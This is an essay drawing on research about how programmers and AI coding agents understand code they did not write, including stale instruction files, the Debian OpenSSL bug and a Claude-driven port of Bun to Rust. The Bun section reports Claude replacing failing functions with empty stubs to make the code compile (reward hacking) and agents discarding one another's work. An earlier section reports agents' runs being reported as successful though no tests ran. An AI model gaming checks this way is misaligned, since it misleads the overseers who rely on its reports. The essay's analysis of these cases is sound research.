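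Rules about the structure of the code were less reliable. Of 184 rules about which parts of a program may use which others, the code already violated 33 when they were written. One project's file prohibited a library in business code that already used it in 107 places. Ghimire and Damian think that such rules often describe the structure a team wants, for example because it is gradually replacing an old library. A new colleague would probably hear about this from the team, but an agent sees only the rule and the 107 violations. Including the reason for each rule would help, but in a survey of popular projects that Ghimire and Damian cite, 74% of the instructions for agents came without one.

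Coding agents tend to follow an instruction file when it conflicts with the code. Xu and Wu (2026), in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, built 40 small projects in which the file and the code followed different conventions, such as how the program reports its progress. Two agents, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex CLI, followed the outdated file in 90.1% of their choices. Claude Code pointed out the conflict in 79 of its 80 runs but still mostly followed the file. Codex rewrote existing code to match the file in 20 of its 80 runs, and the project's original tests then failed in 17 of those 20.

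Xu and Wu attribute this to how the harness presents the two sources. The model receives the file as an instruction and the code as tool output, and developers train models to give tool output less authority so that text hidden in a web page can't take control of them. Adding one sentence telling the agents to follow the existing code in case of conflict raised the share of choices that matched the code from 4.2% to 91.4%. The same sentence would do harm in the project with the 107 exceptions by encouraging agents to keep using the library that the team had prohibited. Which source an agent should follow depends on why the two conflict, which someone with the theory of the program would know.

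Outdated instructions can also do damage that doesn't show in the result. *When Instruction Files Go Stale* (Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues, 2026) tested three outdated instructions from real projects. Two Claude models fixed bugs with each instruction left as it was, corrected or removed. One instruction was a command for running tests in a folder that no longer existed. The agents used the old folder in 78 of the 80 runs with this instruction, and fixed the bug in 79. But in 19 of the 40 runs with Claude Sonnet 5.5, the first check of the repair ran no tests, although the system reported success. The agents ignored another outdated instruction in all 84 runs because their tasks never required it. The agents weren't asked to correct the instruction files, and none did in any of the 732 runs, so the next agent would meet the same error.

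Correct files don't clearly make agents more successful either. In *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (2026), Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues tested four agents on 138 tasks from 12 projects whose developers had written instruction files. These files raised the success rate by 2.4% on average, which could easily be due to chance (p = 0.21). Files written by the models themselves lowered it by 2%, which could also be due to chance, and raised the cost by 23%. Overviews of the code didn't help the agents find the relevant files sooner. Specific instructions did have an effect. Agents used a tool called uv 1.6 times per task if the file mentioned it, and almost never otherwise. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) found no improvement in correctness in three other projects, though it could not rule out gains of up to 10 or 15 percentage points.

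These results come from single tasks that the researchers graded by running tests, and group B's patches might well have passed such tests. Researchers would have to examine a program's structure to find out whether instruction files protect it. Ghimire and Damian cite one study that did, in which a document about the intended design made a model's code follow that design more closely.

### A program that never had a group A

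Naur's dead programs once had a team that could explain them, but the weights of a trained network never did. Nobody chose the weights or intended a particular structure for them, so nobody can justify one of them as group A could justify a part of its compiler. An AI proposing to edit the weights would have no equivalent of group A to review its proposal and no description of an intended structure to check it against.

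People can still build a theory of a network afterwards, through experiments. Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude adds two numbers, which gave them something like Naur's first ability for a very small part of the network. They still understand much less than group A did, since they can't tell from this how best to add a new skill to the network without disturbing the others.

AI companies partly avoid the problem by doing what Naur recommended for dead programs. When they want a substantially better model, they often train a new one instead of repairing the old weights. The theory that matters most is then that of the architecture and the training algorithm, which, unlike the weights, people wrote. Those people may know why they chose a certain mixture of data, or which alternatives failed, without having written it down. An AI system that takes over this code is in group B's position,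 and how well it does may depend on whether it can ask the people who wrote it.

In one way, training code should be easier to inherit than the compiler. The reason for a setting is often just that other settings gave worse results, and a company can record those results or an AI can repeat the experiments. But the people who wrote the training code are less useful as reviewers than Group A, who could see at once that a patch was wrong. They often have to train a model to find out whether a change helps.

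## How much of developers' time goes into understanding code

Since the 1980s, the usual estimate has been that programmers spend about half their working time trying to understand code, though the evidence is mostly anecdotal. If the estimate is right, an AI that understood code much faster than people do could save a lot of the work of changing programs, including the ones that train AI models.

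In *Measuring Program Comprehension* (2018), Xia, Bao and colleagues tried to replace the anecdotes with measurements. For two weeks, they recorded what developers at two outsourcing companies in China did on their computers. After excluding four people who had worked less than five hours and a newcomer who had worked 96 hours, they had 3,148 hours of data from 78 professionals on seven projects, the largest with 11 million lines of code.

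### From mouse clicks to categories

The recording software logged mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes, along with the time and the window. It grouped actions less than a second apart into bursts and sorted the bursts by fixed rules. A burst of mostly ordinary typing counted as editing. Picking a file from the project's list or using a search engine counted as navigation. Reading a program's output, or moving the mouse over a page without clicking, counted as comprehension. The researchers also counted pauses between bursts as comprehension if they lasted more than one second and less than five minutes. The rest was labeled "other", which seems to include longer breaks.

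Suppose a developer types for eight seconds, pauses for forty, and then takes a second to open another file. The log would show eight seconds of editing, forty of comprehension and one of navigation, but during the pause she might have been rereading a function, planning her next line or thinking about something else.

By these rules, the developers spent 57.6% of their time on comprehension, 24.0% on navigation, 5.0% on editing and 13.4% on other things. Nearly half of the comprehension time was in web browsers, where they looked for solutions, tested web pages and read email. The share varied a good deal between groups:

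| Group | Time spent on comprehension |
|---|---|
| Less than 3 years' experience | 66.4% |
| 3 to 5 years | 56.0% |
| More than 5 years | 44.4% |
| Projects in maintenance (already released) | 63.2% |
| Projects in development | 53.5% |

The paper gives the same two figures, 63.2% and 53.5%, for Java and C# projects as it does for maintenance and development. This is probably a copying error, since the groups contain different projects. But the averages for the seven projects, weighted by the number of participants, are still about eight points higher for maintenance than for development. It is harder to tell whether maintenance caused the difference. Two of the three maintenance projects were in Java and used many outside libraries, which also take time to understand. The third was in C#, and its 55.8% was about the same as the 56.2% for a C# project still in development. Developers also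 mentioned staff turnover. One said that a maintenance team sometimes lost half its members, and the replacements had to learn the code from the beginning.

Experience has a larger effect, but the share of time spent understanding code also falls when someone has more other work to do, so a smaller share doesn't necessarily mean faster understanding. One developer who had worked on more than 20 projects could often tell from a requirements document how the code would look, because most of the projects were similar. An unfamiliar kind of project would still take a lot of time. The figure for senior staff surprised this developer when the researchers later shared the results, because senior people review other people's code and design whole systems.

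### Why other studies report 35% and 70%

Xia and colleagues compare their result with two earlier ones, of about 35% and 70%. The 35% is the share of time spent on the mechanics of navigation, such as scrolling, stepping through search results and finding code again after losing it, rather than on understanding code. It comes from *An Exploratory Study of How Developers Seek, Relate, and Collect Relevant Information* (Ko, Myers and colleagues, 2006), which gave ten students with Java experience 70 minutes to fix three faults and add two features in a 503-line drawing program without comments or documentation. The researchers calculated the figure from screen recordings. The students spent only about a fifth of their time reading code, and another fifth editing it.

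The 70% figure comes from *I Know What You Did Last Summer* (Minelli, Mocci and Lanza, 2015), whose method Xia and colleagues adapted. Minelli and colleagues recorded 18 people programming in Pharo, a development environment for the language Smalltalk. Xia and colleagues say the study had 700 hours of data, but it had 197, and three doctoral students supplied 86% of the data.

| Activity | Xia and colleagues | Minelli and colleagues |
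|---|---|---|
| Comprehension | 57.6% | 69.9% |
| Navigation | 24.0% | 3.6% |
| Editing | 5.0% | 4.9% |
| Moving and resizing windows | Not separate | 13.8% |
| Other, or outside the development environment | 13.4% | 7.9% |

The two studies agree almost exactly on editing and differ most on navigation, which some researchers would count as part of comprehension. Adding navigation to comprehension reverses the order of the studies, giving 81.6% for Xia and colleagues and 73.4% for Minelli and colleagues. Part of the difference comes from web browsers. Xia and colleagues divided browser time between searching and reading, whereas Minelli and colleagues recorded only that someone had left Pharo. The work also differed, since one group was working for clients and the other on their own projects.

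### Whether a pause is understanding

Both high figures depend on what people do when they aren't touching the keyboard or mouse. In the data from Minelli and colleagues, pauses of more than a second account for 65.5 of the 69.9 percentage points. They acknowledge that a programmer might have spent a pause looking at a phone, and that time outside Pharo, which they didn't count, might have been spent reading documentation. They expected these errors to cancel out but had not checked.

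The estimate also depends on how long a pause must be to count as comprehension. When Xia and colleagues raised the threshold from half a second to a second and a half, comprehension's share of developers' time fell from 61.1% to 53.0%. This eight-point drop is about as large as the gap between maintenance and development, though the share stayed above half throughout.

To check their categories, Xia and colleagues had two developers each go through four hours of recordings of their own screens and classify what they had been doing. The developers' totals matched the software's to within 0.23 percentage points. This supports the sorting rules, but the check covered only eight of more than three thousand hours, and the developers were labelling stretches that the software had already marked off.

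A more basic difficulty is that thinking about new code looks the same in a log as thinking about old code. A developer who fully understands a function may still need two minutes to decide what to add to it. The opposite error is also possible, because programmers sometimes add a line just to see what the program does, and the log counts this as editing.

The logs also can't show whether anyone understood anything. In the experiment by Ko and colleagues, 88% of searches led to nothing that the student later used, and the students spent an average of 25 minutes inspecting irrelevant code. Eight of the nine students who worked on one fault noticed that it left part of the drawing area unpainted, and looked for a function with "paint" in its name. The one they found wasn't responsible for the fault. By the rules of the field studies, the time they spent puzzling over it would count as comprehension.

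So 58% is a reasonable estimate of the share of time these professionals spent reading and thinking, but it is probably too high for the share they spent understanding existing code. The finding that typing takes up very little of the working day is more reliable.

### What developers are trying to find out

Xia and colleagues examined 200 sessions in which someone had spent more than 20 minutes on comprehension, to see what took so long. Missing or inadequate comments slowed developers in 46% of the sessions, searching through web results in 42%, missing or unclear documents in 40% and meaningless names in 38%. In one program, five objects for reading files were named br1 to br5, and developers kept going back to check which was which. One developer spent more than two hours on a requirements document whose rules for transferring a fund were too short and unclear.

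These two delays are of different kinds. A programmer can find the meaning of br3 a few lines further up in the code, but would have to learn the rule for transferring the fund from whoever wanted the program.

Ko, DeLine and Venolia studied this difference at Microsoft in *Information Needs in Collocated Software Development Teams* (2007). They watched 17 developers at work and sorted what the developers wanted to know into 21 kinds of information. Developers could easily use ordinary tools to learn about the structure of the code, such as what calls a particular function, but had more trouble finding out what had happened in a running program. They most often put off searching for the code that had put a program into a particular state and for the circumstances in which a fault occurred. They had many possible explanations to test, bug reports sometimes left out crucial details, and the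 colleague who knew the answer was not always available.

The questions that most often went unanswered also included why someone had written the code in a particular way. If a variable had an odd value, for example, the developers had to decide whether the designer had expected that value and chosen to ignore it, or had overlooked it. Some looked for the reason in the history of changes or in old bug reports, but in most cases only colleagues knew it. One developer complained that after long design meetings the team wrote down what it had decided but never why. Fifteen of the 17 developers postponed decisions because they lacked this kind of knowledge.

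Levy and Feitelson, in *Understanding Large-Scale Software Systems*, heard much the same from 11 experienced developers and managers, and checked their conclusions with a survey of 56 professionals. They distinguish several levels of understanding by what each lets a programmer do. A programmer can use a function that recognises faces knowing only its inputs and outputs. Changing the function requires knowing how it works, and making it much faster may require knowing how it interacts with things outside it, such as the layout of the computer's memory.

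Levy and Feitelson call the remaining level "unboxable", because nobody can recover it from the code alone. It consists of the assumptions and considerations behind a design, and it overlaps with what Naur called the theory of a program. For example, the code of a file system shows whether a program has to wait while the system fetches a file, but not why the designers chose that behaviour. Programmers need this knowledge to change a program without introducing new faults, and a team loses it when a developer leaves. One interviewee said that people could still fix bugs in some parts of a program, although nobody understood the philosophy behind those parts any more.

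The same interviewee said of deep learning that even knowing how each layer of a neural network passes data to the next, and which parts run on which chips, "still I will not have a clue what my code does".

Interviewees also said they avoid understanding code when they can. They rely on a library because many other people use it, or they make a change and run the tests to see whether anything breaks. One called such tests an "automation of understanding". The interviewees came from a handful of companies in one country, so their views may not be typical. But most people in the survey agreed that understanding code can require information that isn't in the code.

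### What a faster reader would save

None of these studies involved AI, so any estimate of how much time it would save is an inference. The clearest saving is in finding and reading code. The students' drawing program is about 5,000 tokens, at roughly ten tokens a line, so a language model could read all of it before starting and would not need to scroll back. Long functions and names like br3 would probably not slow it down much. It would also need fewer web searches. One of the developers in China tried three queries before finding out how to connect a Java program to a database, which a current model could explain from its training data.

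Large programs can be too big for an AI system's context window. One of the projects in China had 10 million lines, or about 100 million tokens, which is 100 times what a context window of a million tokens can hold. An AI agent working on it would have to choose what to read. A misleading name could send it to the wrong part of the code, as happened with the students, but it would lose less time on each mistake.

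Experience is harder to assess. A model trained on a vast amount of code resembles a senior developer who has seen many similar projects, but an agent that starts each session with no memory of the project is more like a newcomer to a maintenance team, because it has to relearn the codebase each time.

Reading code faster would save much less time when the answer depends on running the program. One developer at Microsoft needed a tester nine time zones away to reproduce a fault because nobody else had a machine with the right configuration. An AI would also have needed that machine to reproduce the fault.

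The time an AI saves on questions about why the code is as it is depends on whether anyone wrote the reason down. The developers at Microsoft rarely searched old documents and emails, partly because they expected them to be out of date. An AI could read all of them, and every recorded change to the code, and would probably find some reasons that people miss. If only a colleague remembers the reason, the AI has to ask and wait for a reply, as a person would. If that colleague has left, the AI can still remove a puzzling line and run the tests. But if the tests pass, the line may be unnecessary, or it may guard against something that nobody thought to test.

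## The Debian OpenSSL error: a small change to code that was not understood

In May 2006, the programmer Kurt Roeckx disabled two lines of code that seemed to do little except trigger warnings. That was true of one line, but the other supplied nearly all the randomness used to make cryptographic keys on Debian, the version of Linux he worked on. For about two years, computers running Debian made keys that an attacker could guess.

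Roeckx worked on Debian, a free operating system based on Linux, from which Ubuntu and several others derive. Debian distributes other people's programs as packages, sometimes after changing them. Roeckx maintained the package for OpenSSL, a library of encryption code that many other programs use, but other people had written the library itself.

### What the two lines did

A key is secure only if nobody can guess the random numbers used to generate it. A program can't produce unpredictable numbers on its own, because it does the same thing every time it starts from the same state. OpenSSL therefore keeps a pool, an area of memory where it mixes in data from outside the program. The most important data are random bytes from the operating system, which derives them from sources such as the exact timing of signals from the computer's devices. OpenSSL calculates its random numbers from the pool.

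Both of the lines that Roeckx disabled contained the same instruction:

MD_Update(&m,buf,j);

This mixes j bytes into the pool from a stretch of memory called buf. Edge (2008) explains in *Debian vulnerability has widespread effects* that the instruction's effect depends on which function it is in. Line 247 was in the function that adds randomness to the pool, so buf normally held the random bytes. Line 467 was in the function that hands out random numbers, where buf was the memory the calling program had supplied for the output. OpenSSL mixed in whatever that memory already contained before overwriting it. Removing line 247 therefore kept almost all the random bytes out of the pool, while removing line 467 might have lost only a little randomness.

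The warnings came from Valgrind, a tool that checks how programs use memory. It had found that OpenSSL was reading memory before anything had been written to it. Such memory contains leftover data from earlier use, so a program that depends on it can behave differently from one run to the next. Reading it is usually a mistake, but a random number generator is a rare exception. Laurie (2008), a member of the OpenSSL team, wrote in *The perils of security tools* that adding the leftover data could do no harm and might do some good. But the warnings also appeared when people checked programs that used OpenSSL, and made it hard to spot warnings about real errors.

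Crispin F. (2003) had already told Valgrind's mailing list that the problem was a known issue in OpenSSL. The OpenSSL developers had also provided a setting that switched off line 467 for anyone who wanted a clean check. They called it PURIFY, after a tool similar to Valgrind.

Line 247 had no such setting, and it caused warnings much less often. Suppose OpenSSL sets aside 100 bytes and asks the operating system to fill them, but receives only 60. It then mixes in all 100, and Valgrind correctly warns about the last 40. Someone who disables the line to stop the warning also throws away the 60 good bytes. A safe repair would have changed the code that passed in the unfilled bytes. According to *Lessons from the Debian/OpenSSL Fiasco* (Cox, 2008), one of the original bug reports to Debian contained a correct repair, but the maintainer argued that the fault must lie in the shared function because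 several parts of the program led to the same warning.

### The question and the reply

Richard Kettlewell had reported the warnings to Debian on 19 April 2006, under the heading *valgrind-clean the RNG* (random number generator). On 1 May, Roeckx wrote to openssl-dev, a public mailing list, quoting the two lines with their line numbers. He said the best option he could see was to disable both, and added, "But I have no idea what effect this really has on the RNG." As far as he could tell, the change might leave the pool with less randomness, but he doubted that unwritten memory contained much. He asked what people thought about removing the lines.

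Ulf Möller, who had an openssl.org address, replied about three hours later: "Not much. If it helps with debugging, I'm in favor of removing them." The next day, someone else reported that the PURIFY setting had stopped the warnings in their tests. This suggested a safe solution, but the same person also agreed that leaving out the uninitialized memory would help.

Roeckx disabled both lines. Debian's announcement of a new package that month, *Accepted openssl 0.9.8b-1* (2006), describes the change as no longer adding uninitialised data to the random number generator, which was what he intended. Debian's security advisory of 13 May 2008, *New openssl packages fix predictable random number generator* (Weimer, 2008), gives a later package, from 17 September 2006, as the first vulnerable one. The fault lasted 20 or 24 months, depending on which date is right.

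Laurie blamed Debian for not sending its change to the OpenSSL team, who he said would have "fallen about laughing" before explaining why it was a terrible idea. He also offered the rule "never fix a bug you don't understand." The blog post *Thoughtfulness on the OpenSSL bug* (2008) objects that people sometimes think they understand code when they don't. Roeckx, however, knew that he didn't understand the change's effect, and he asked about it.

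His question had reached at least one person from the project, but its wording didn't lead anyone to check the code. It didn't name the functions that contained the two lines, and the PURIFY setting around one of them made it easy to assume that both were optional. Möller may also have thought that Roeckx wanted a temporary version for debugging. Roeckx didn't say he would distribute the change to every Debian user, and he never sent the finished change for review. *Debian, OpenSSL, and a lack of cooperation* (Edge, 2008) reports that Laurie later said openssl-dev was the wrong list for such questions. But OpenSSL's website described it as the place to discuss the library's development, and the address Laurie recommended wasn't in the documentation.

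A proper review might have caught the mistake, but it was not certain to. In *The actual change*, written the day after the advisory, Hudson (2008) said that he missed the difference between the two lines when he first read the change, even though he knew it had caused a serious fault, and that he had to look at the whole file.

Some of what Roeckx needed to know was therefore in the code. Nobody had written a comment beside line 247 explaining that all the randomness came in through it, but a reader could have worked this out by checking where the function was used. This makes the case different from group B's compiler, or from design decisions whose reasons only a colleague remembers. An AI that can read a whole library in seconds would have a good chance of avoiding this error if it looked beyond the two lines and the warning.

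### How few keys remained

With line 247 gone, the function that added randomness still mixed in the number of bytes it received, but not the bytes themselves. An attacker could predict those byte counts from the program's code. The only input that varied much was the process number, which the operating system gives each running program. OpenSSL mixed in this number every time it produced random numbers. Linux computers at the time normally used process numbers up to 32,767, so a given kind of computer could make at most 32,767 different keys of one type and size.

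A few other conditions also affected the result. Yilek, Rescorla and colleagues (2009), in *When Private Keys are Public*, generated all the possible keys for three kinds of computer, which store numbers in memory in different ways. They also had to allow for a file called .rnd, which was meant to supply extra randomness. Because of the fault, the contents of the file no longer mattered, only whether it existed, and different versions of OpenSSL treated a missing file differently. Counting zero as a process number, this gave:

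32,768 process numbers × 3 kinds of computer × 3 cases for the file = 294,912 keys

Guessing one of these keys is about as hard as guessing the results of 18 coin tosses. Generating the full list for a common key size took hours or days. An attacker could then look up someone's public key, which people share freely, in the list and find the matching secret private key. With that key, the attacker could log in as that person or impersonate a website.

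Installing a corrected package did not replace the weak keys that people had already made. Some people had copied these keys to computers that had never run Debian, which made those computers vulnerable too. Yilek and colleagues checked more than 50,000 web servers almost daily, starting four days after the announcement, and found weak keys on 751. Nearly six months later, 30% of the servers that had started with a weak key still had one. Some companies that certify websites kept issuing certificates for weak keys.

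### Why the fault stayed hidden

To guard against this problem, OpenSSL estimated how much randomness the pool contained and returned an error if there was too little. But it based the estimate on figures supplied by the calling programs for how much randomness they were adding. After the change, the function still counted these amounts but discarded the data, so the estimate stayed high enough that no error appeared.

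Ordinary tests would have passed as well. Each process's output still looked random, but another process with the same process number, even on a different computer, produced the same output. Cox could not think of a plausible test that would have found the fault. One of his readers suggested generating 100,000 keys and looking for patterns, which could have worked if each key came from a new process. A smaller test might have missed the fault, because Linux normally assigns process numbers in order, so a thousand keys made one after another on the same computer could all be different. Cox adds that if OpenSSL hadn't mixed in the process number, every computer would have made the same key and someone would probably have noticed much sooner.

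At least two groups of people did see the symptoms. In *I discovered the Debian OpenSSL bug* (2024), an administrator describes setting up many Debian servers in 2007 and finding that more than half had the same key. The setup script always started the same number of programs before making the key, so the process number was always the same. When the administrator tried to reproduce the problem, each extra command typed to investigate used up a process number and changed the key. The administrator gave up, replaced the duplicate keys and didn't report anything.

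In early May 2008, GitHub found that some users could get into other users' projects. In *How I Tripped Over the Debian Weak Keys Vulnerability*, Palmer (2024) recalls that the first suspected cause was a change he had recently made to GitHub's login software. In fact, pairs of strangers had identical keys. This should practically never happen, but with only 32,768 equally likely keys, the chance that at least two people share one exceeds 50% once there are 214 people. By the time the advisory came out, GitHub's staff had noticed that all the users involved had Debian or Ubuntu.

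Luciano Bello discovered the cause, also by accident. In a chat log that one of Cox's readers posted, Bello said he needed a lot of prime numbers and kept getting some of the same ones.

### How often repairs introduce faults

The Debian error had unusually severe consequences, but faulty repairs are common. In *How Do Fixes Become Bugs?*, Yin, Yuan and colleagues (2011) examined samples of fixes for bugs found after release in Linux, OpenSolaris, FreeBSD and a commercial operating system developed over 12 years. At least 14.8% to 24.4% of the fixes, depending on the system, were incorrect and affected users. Of the fixes for bugs that depend on the timing of simultaneous operations, 39% were incorrect.

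Other estimates are lower, partly because they count different things. Capers Jones, a software measurement specialist quoted in *Incorrect bug fixes* (2011), estimated that roughly 7% of repairs introduce a new defect, and more than 20% in some very complex and badly structured programs. Yin and colleagues studied incorrect fixes in general, which do not always add a new defect. *Has the Bug Really Been Fixed?* (Gu, Barr and colleagues, 2010) examined the bug databases of three Java projects, Ant, AspectJ and Rhino, and found that bad fixes made up as much as 9% of all bugs, not of all repairs.

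Yin and colleagues concluded that the people who made and reviewed incorrect fixes usually didn't know enough about the code. For example, they report that developers who had never worked on the files in question made 27% of the incorrect fixes. This is hard to interpret without the same figure for correct fixes. If such developers also made 27% of those, there would be no sign that inexperience with the files made incorrect fixes more likely.

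In *Don't Touch My Code!*, Bird, Nagappan and colleagues (2011) studied the components of Windows Vista and Windows 7. For each component, they measured the share of changes made by its main contributor and the number of minor contributors, who had each made less than 5% of the changes (Software Archeology @ RIT, *Week 8 Status*, 2015). These measures were related to both faults found before release and failures afterwards.

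The obvious explanation is that people who rarely work on a component don't understand it well. Another possible explanation is that a component that is large, complicated or full of faults to begin with is likely to need changes from more people. In that case, minor contributors could be a sign of trouble without causing it, and giving the component a single owner wouldn't help much. A count of changes is also only a rough measure of knowledge, since someone can study code for weeks without changing it.

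*An Analysis of the Effect of Code Ownership on Software Quality* (Gall, Devanbu and colleagues, 2010) found the relationship in Windows Vista, the programming tool Eclipse and the web browser Firefox, but its strength varied between the projects. *Code Ownership in Open-Source Software*, by Foucault, Falleri and Blanc, repeated the analysis on seven open-source Java projects. According to *Code Ownership and Software Quality*, a later study at Microsoft, those results cast doubt on whether ownership affects quality in general. The evidence fits the idea that lack of knowledge causes faults, but the Debian case shows more directly how this can happen, because the chain of events is on record.

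### Changes to machine-learning systems

In OpenSSL, it was at least possible to say exactly what each line did and to repair the fault by putting one line back. Machine-learning systems are often harder to change safely because training adapts each part to all the others. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley and colleagues at Google, 2015) calls this entanglement and sums it up as "changing anything changes everything". If the values of one input change, training may give different weights to all the other inputs. Adding or removing an input, choosing different training data or adjusting a setting of the training algorithm can have the same effect.

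One consequence is that correcting an error can make a system worse. Suppose that a shop sells 10 ice creams for every degree of temperature, and a model learns to predict its sales from a thermometer that reads two degrees too low. Training will arrive at this rule:

sales = 10 × reading + 20

On a 25-degree day, the thermometer shows 23 and the model correctly predicts 250. If someone repairs the thermometer, it shows 25 and the model predicts 270. The added 20 had made up for the fault, although nobody put it there for that purpose. An AI agent that kept only changes that raised the score would reject the repair, unless it also retrained the model.

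Faults in training code can also go unnoticed because nobody knows in advance how good the model should be. A compiler that produces the wrong instructions has clearly failed, but a model's score of 71% may be the best that its data and design allow, or the model might have scored 74% without a mistake in the code. Scores also vary by chance between training runs, which makes a small drop caused by a fault harder to recognise.

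Elana Simon described a fault of this kind in 2025, in *The bug that taught me more about PyTorch than years of using it*. Simon was using PyTorch, a widely used library for training neural networks, to train a network with an encoder and a decoder. The network's error stopped falling earlier than expected. The encoder's weights were not changing at all, but there was no error message, and a poor choice of settings seemed the likely reason. On Apple's graphics processors, if a matrix was stored in an unusual order, certain PyTorch operations calculated the right result but wrote it to a temporary copy that the program then threw away. The encoder's weights were stored in that order because they started as a rearranged copy of the decoder's.

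The decoder kept learning, so the network still improved for a while and looked like an ordinary model with disappointing results. The process number had similarly hidden the Debian fault by keeping the keys from all being identical. Neither fault would have been hard to find for someone who already suspected it. Simon could compare the encoder's weights before and after a training step, but first had to suspect a library that thousands of other people relied on.

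Repairing the training code doesn't repair a model it has already produced, just as Debian's corrected package didn't replace anyone's keys. The developers have to train the model again, or at least continue its training. For a large model this can be so expensive that they would first want to know how much the fault had harmed the model, and they may not be able to find out without training a second one.

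## AI agents at work on large programs they did not write

In a randomised trial in early 2025 by METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, AI tools slowed experienced programmers down on programs they knew well. A little over a year later, AI agents translated a program of half a million lines into another programming language in 11 days. The models had improved a great deal in between, but the two kinds of work also require different amounts of understanding.

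### METR's trials

For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers who regularly contributed to large open-source projects. On average, the projects were about ten years old and had 1.1 million lines of code, and the developers had worked on them for five years. The developers completed 246 real tasks of about two hours each, such as fixing a reported bug. A simulated coin toss determined whether they could use AI on each task. When they could, most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

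The trial measured the change in working time:

S = (average time with AI allowed / average time without AI) − 1

The developers expected AI to reduce the time their tasks took by 24%, and experts in economics and machine learning predicted reductions of 39% and 38%, respectively. AI instead increased the time by 19%, after an adjustment for the difficulty of the tasks. Even afterwards, the developers believed that AI had saved them 20% of their time.

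Screen recordings show that developers spent a smaller share of their time reading and searching when they could use AI, and these are the tasks where its speed at reading code should help most. But they also had to spend time writing prompts, waiting for answers and checking the results. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and every developer reported having to modify AI-written code.

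Part of the problem seems to have been that the AI lacked knowledge that was not in the files. One developer said it behaved like a new contributor and put changes in the wrong places. Another knew that one line had to stay because of an odd case involving older versions, but found such things very hard to explain to the model. AI also slowed the developers more on tasks they already knew how to do. It could help a lot on unfamiliar tasks, and one developer estimated that it had saved three hours on a first attempt at using a feature of the version-control program Git.

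This resembles group B's trouble with the compiler, but the evidence is not strong. Becker and colleagues had too few tasks to compare subgroups reliably. The people who made the remarks about unwritten knowledge also wrongly thought AI had made them faster, so they may have misjudged why it didn't help.

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first. METR (2026) published these estimates in February:

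| Developers | Period | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original 16 | February to June 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Ten of the original 16 | From August 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| 47 new developers | From August 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both later intervals include zero, and METR considers the data unreliable. Some developers refused to take part because they no longer wanted to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, and one finished none of the tasks for which AI was forbidden. The trial therefore tended to miss the people and tasks that AI helped most. The lower pay, $50 an hour instead of $150, probably made this worse. Some developers also worked on something else while an agent was running, which made it hard to tell how long a task had taken.

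METR concludes that AI tools were probably speeding these developers up by early 2026, but that its data are only very weak evidence of how much. It measured the 19% slowdown with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and other models of that time in a code editor, so that figure is little evidence of how later agents perform.

### How Claude moved Bun from Zig to Rust

Bun is a program that runs JavaScript, the main programming language of the web, outside a browser. Jarred Sumner wrote the first version in Zig, a language in which programmers have to manage the release of memory themselves. If they forget to release memory, the program uses more and more of it, and if they release the same memory twice, the program can crash. Rust's compiler prevents many of these mistakes by rejecting most code that uses memory after releasing it and by adding much of the clean-up automatically.

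In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes how he used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 to port Bun from Zig to Rust, translating the code while keeping its behaviour the same. The Zig version had 535,496 lines, excluding comments, and the port took 11 days in May 2026. Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, so most of the figures come from the company that sells the model.

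Sumner first spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to express Bun's usual patterns in Rust, and Claude turned the conversation into a written guide. He then had Claude examine every field of every data structure and trace how long the program needed the memory behind it. Rust often requires this to be written in the code, while the Zig code mostly left it implicit. This step probably required the most understanding of the whole program, because the answer for one field can depend on functions in many other files.

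After a trial on three files, Claude translated all 1,448. Up to 64 copies of Claude worked at once, in four copies of the project. One wrote a piece of code, two others reviewed it, and another applied the corrections. The reviewers saw only the changed code, without the author's reasoning, and had instructions to assume it was wrong. In one case, they found code that called another library to close a data channel and then immediately released the channel's memory. The library closes channels a moment after the call, so it would have used memory Bun had already released, and then released it again. The faulty code had compiled without errors and looked plausible.

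None of the translated code worked at first. The compiler reported about 16,000 errors, which Sumner used as a list of tasks for the agents. Once the code compiled, the agents got Bun's basic commands running and then worked through the failing tests. Bun's tests are written in TypeScript and don't depend on the language Bun itself is written in, so the same tests could check both versions. On Linux there were 60,624 tests, with almost 1.4 million individual checks. In two days, the number of test files with failures fell from 972 to 23. Sumner adopted the new version when every test passed on all six platforms, with none skipped or deleted. He puts the cost at about $165,000 and thinks three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year.

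### What went wrong

About two minutes into the full translation, the agents began interfering with each other. They shared the same files, and some used Git commands that set aside or discarded other agents' unfinished work. Sumner banned these commands. Later, when he asked for every part of the program to compile, Claude replaced functions that had errors with empty stand-ins. This is an example of reward hacking (raising a measured score without achieving what the score was meant to measure). Claude had also begun to write long comments justifying its workarounds, so Sumner told the reviewers to reject any code that needed a paragraph of justification. A few hours later, the problem had gone away.

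The finished port introduced 19 known faults, about one for every 28,000 lines of Zig, and Sumner's team has fixed them all. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. For example, the Zig code added a file to a list inside a check that the result was right. Zig always runs the code inside such a check. Rust leaves the equivalent check, and everything inside it, out of the version that users receive, so Bun stopped adding the file.

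Another fault came from a placeholder number that Claude never replaced. Bun keeps a list of long file names in blocks, and the original block size allowed for 8.4 million names. Claude set the block size to 64, with a comment that the proper value would follow later. This lowered the limit to 270,272 names, which some real projects exceeded but presumably no test did.

The new version also fixes 128 bugs. In one demonstration, Sumner had Bun prepare the same small project for release 2,000 times in a row, which used 6,745 MB of memory with the old version and 609 MB with the new one. Not all of this improvement comes from the translation, because the team also improved its tools for finding memory leaks.

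### Agents that rewrite their own harness

Claude Code, the harness in which Claude did this work, runs on Bun and has used the Rust version since June 2026, so Claude had rewritten part of the software it works in. The programmer Simon Willison found the names of 563 Rust files inside an installed copy of Claude Code. Sumner says that Claude Code now starts 10% faster on Linux and that hardly anyone noticed the change.

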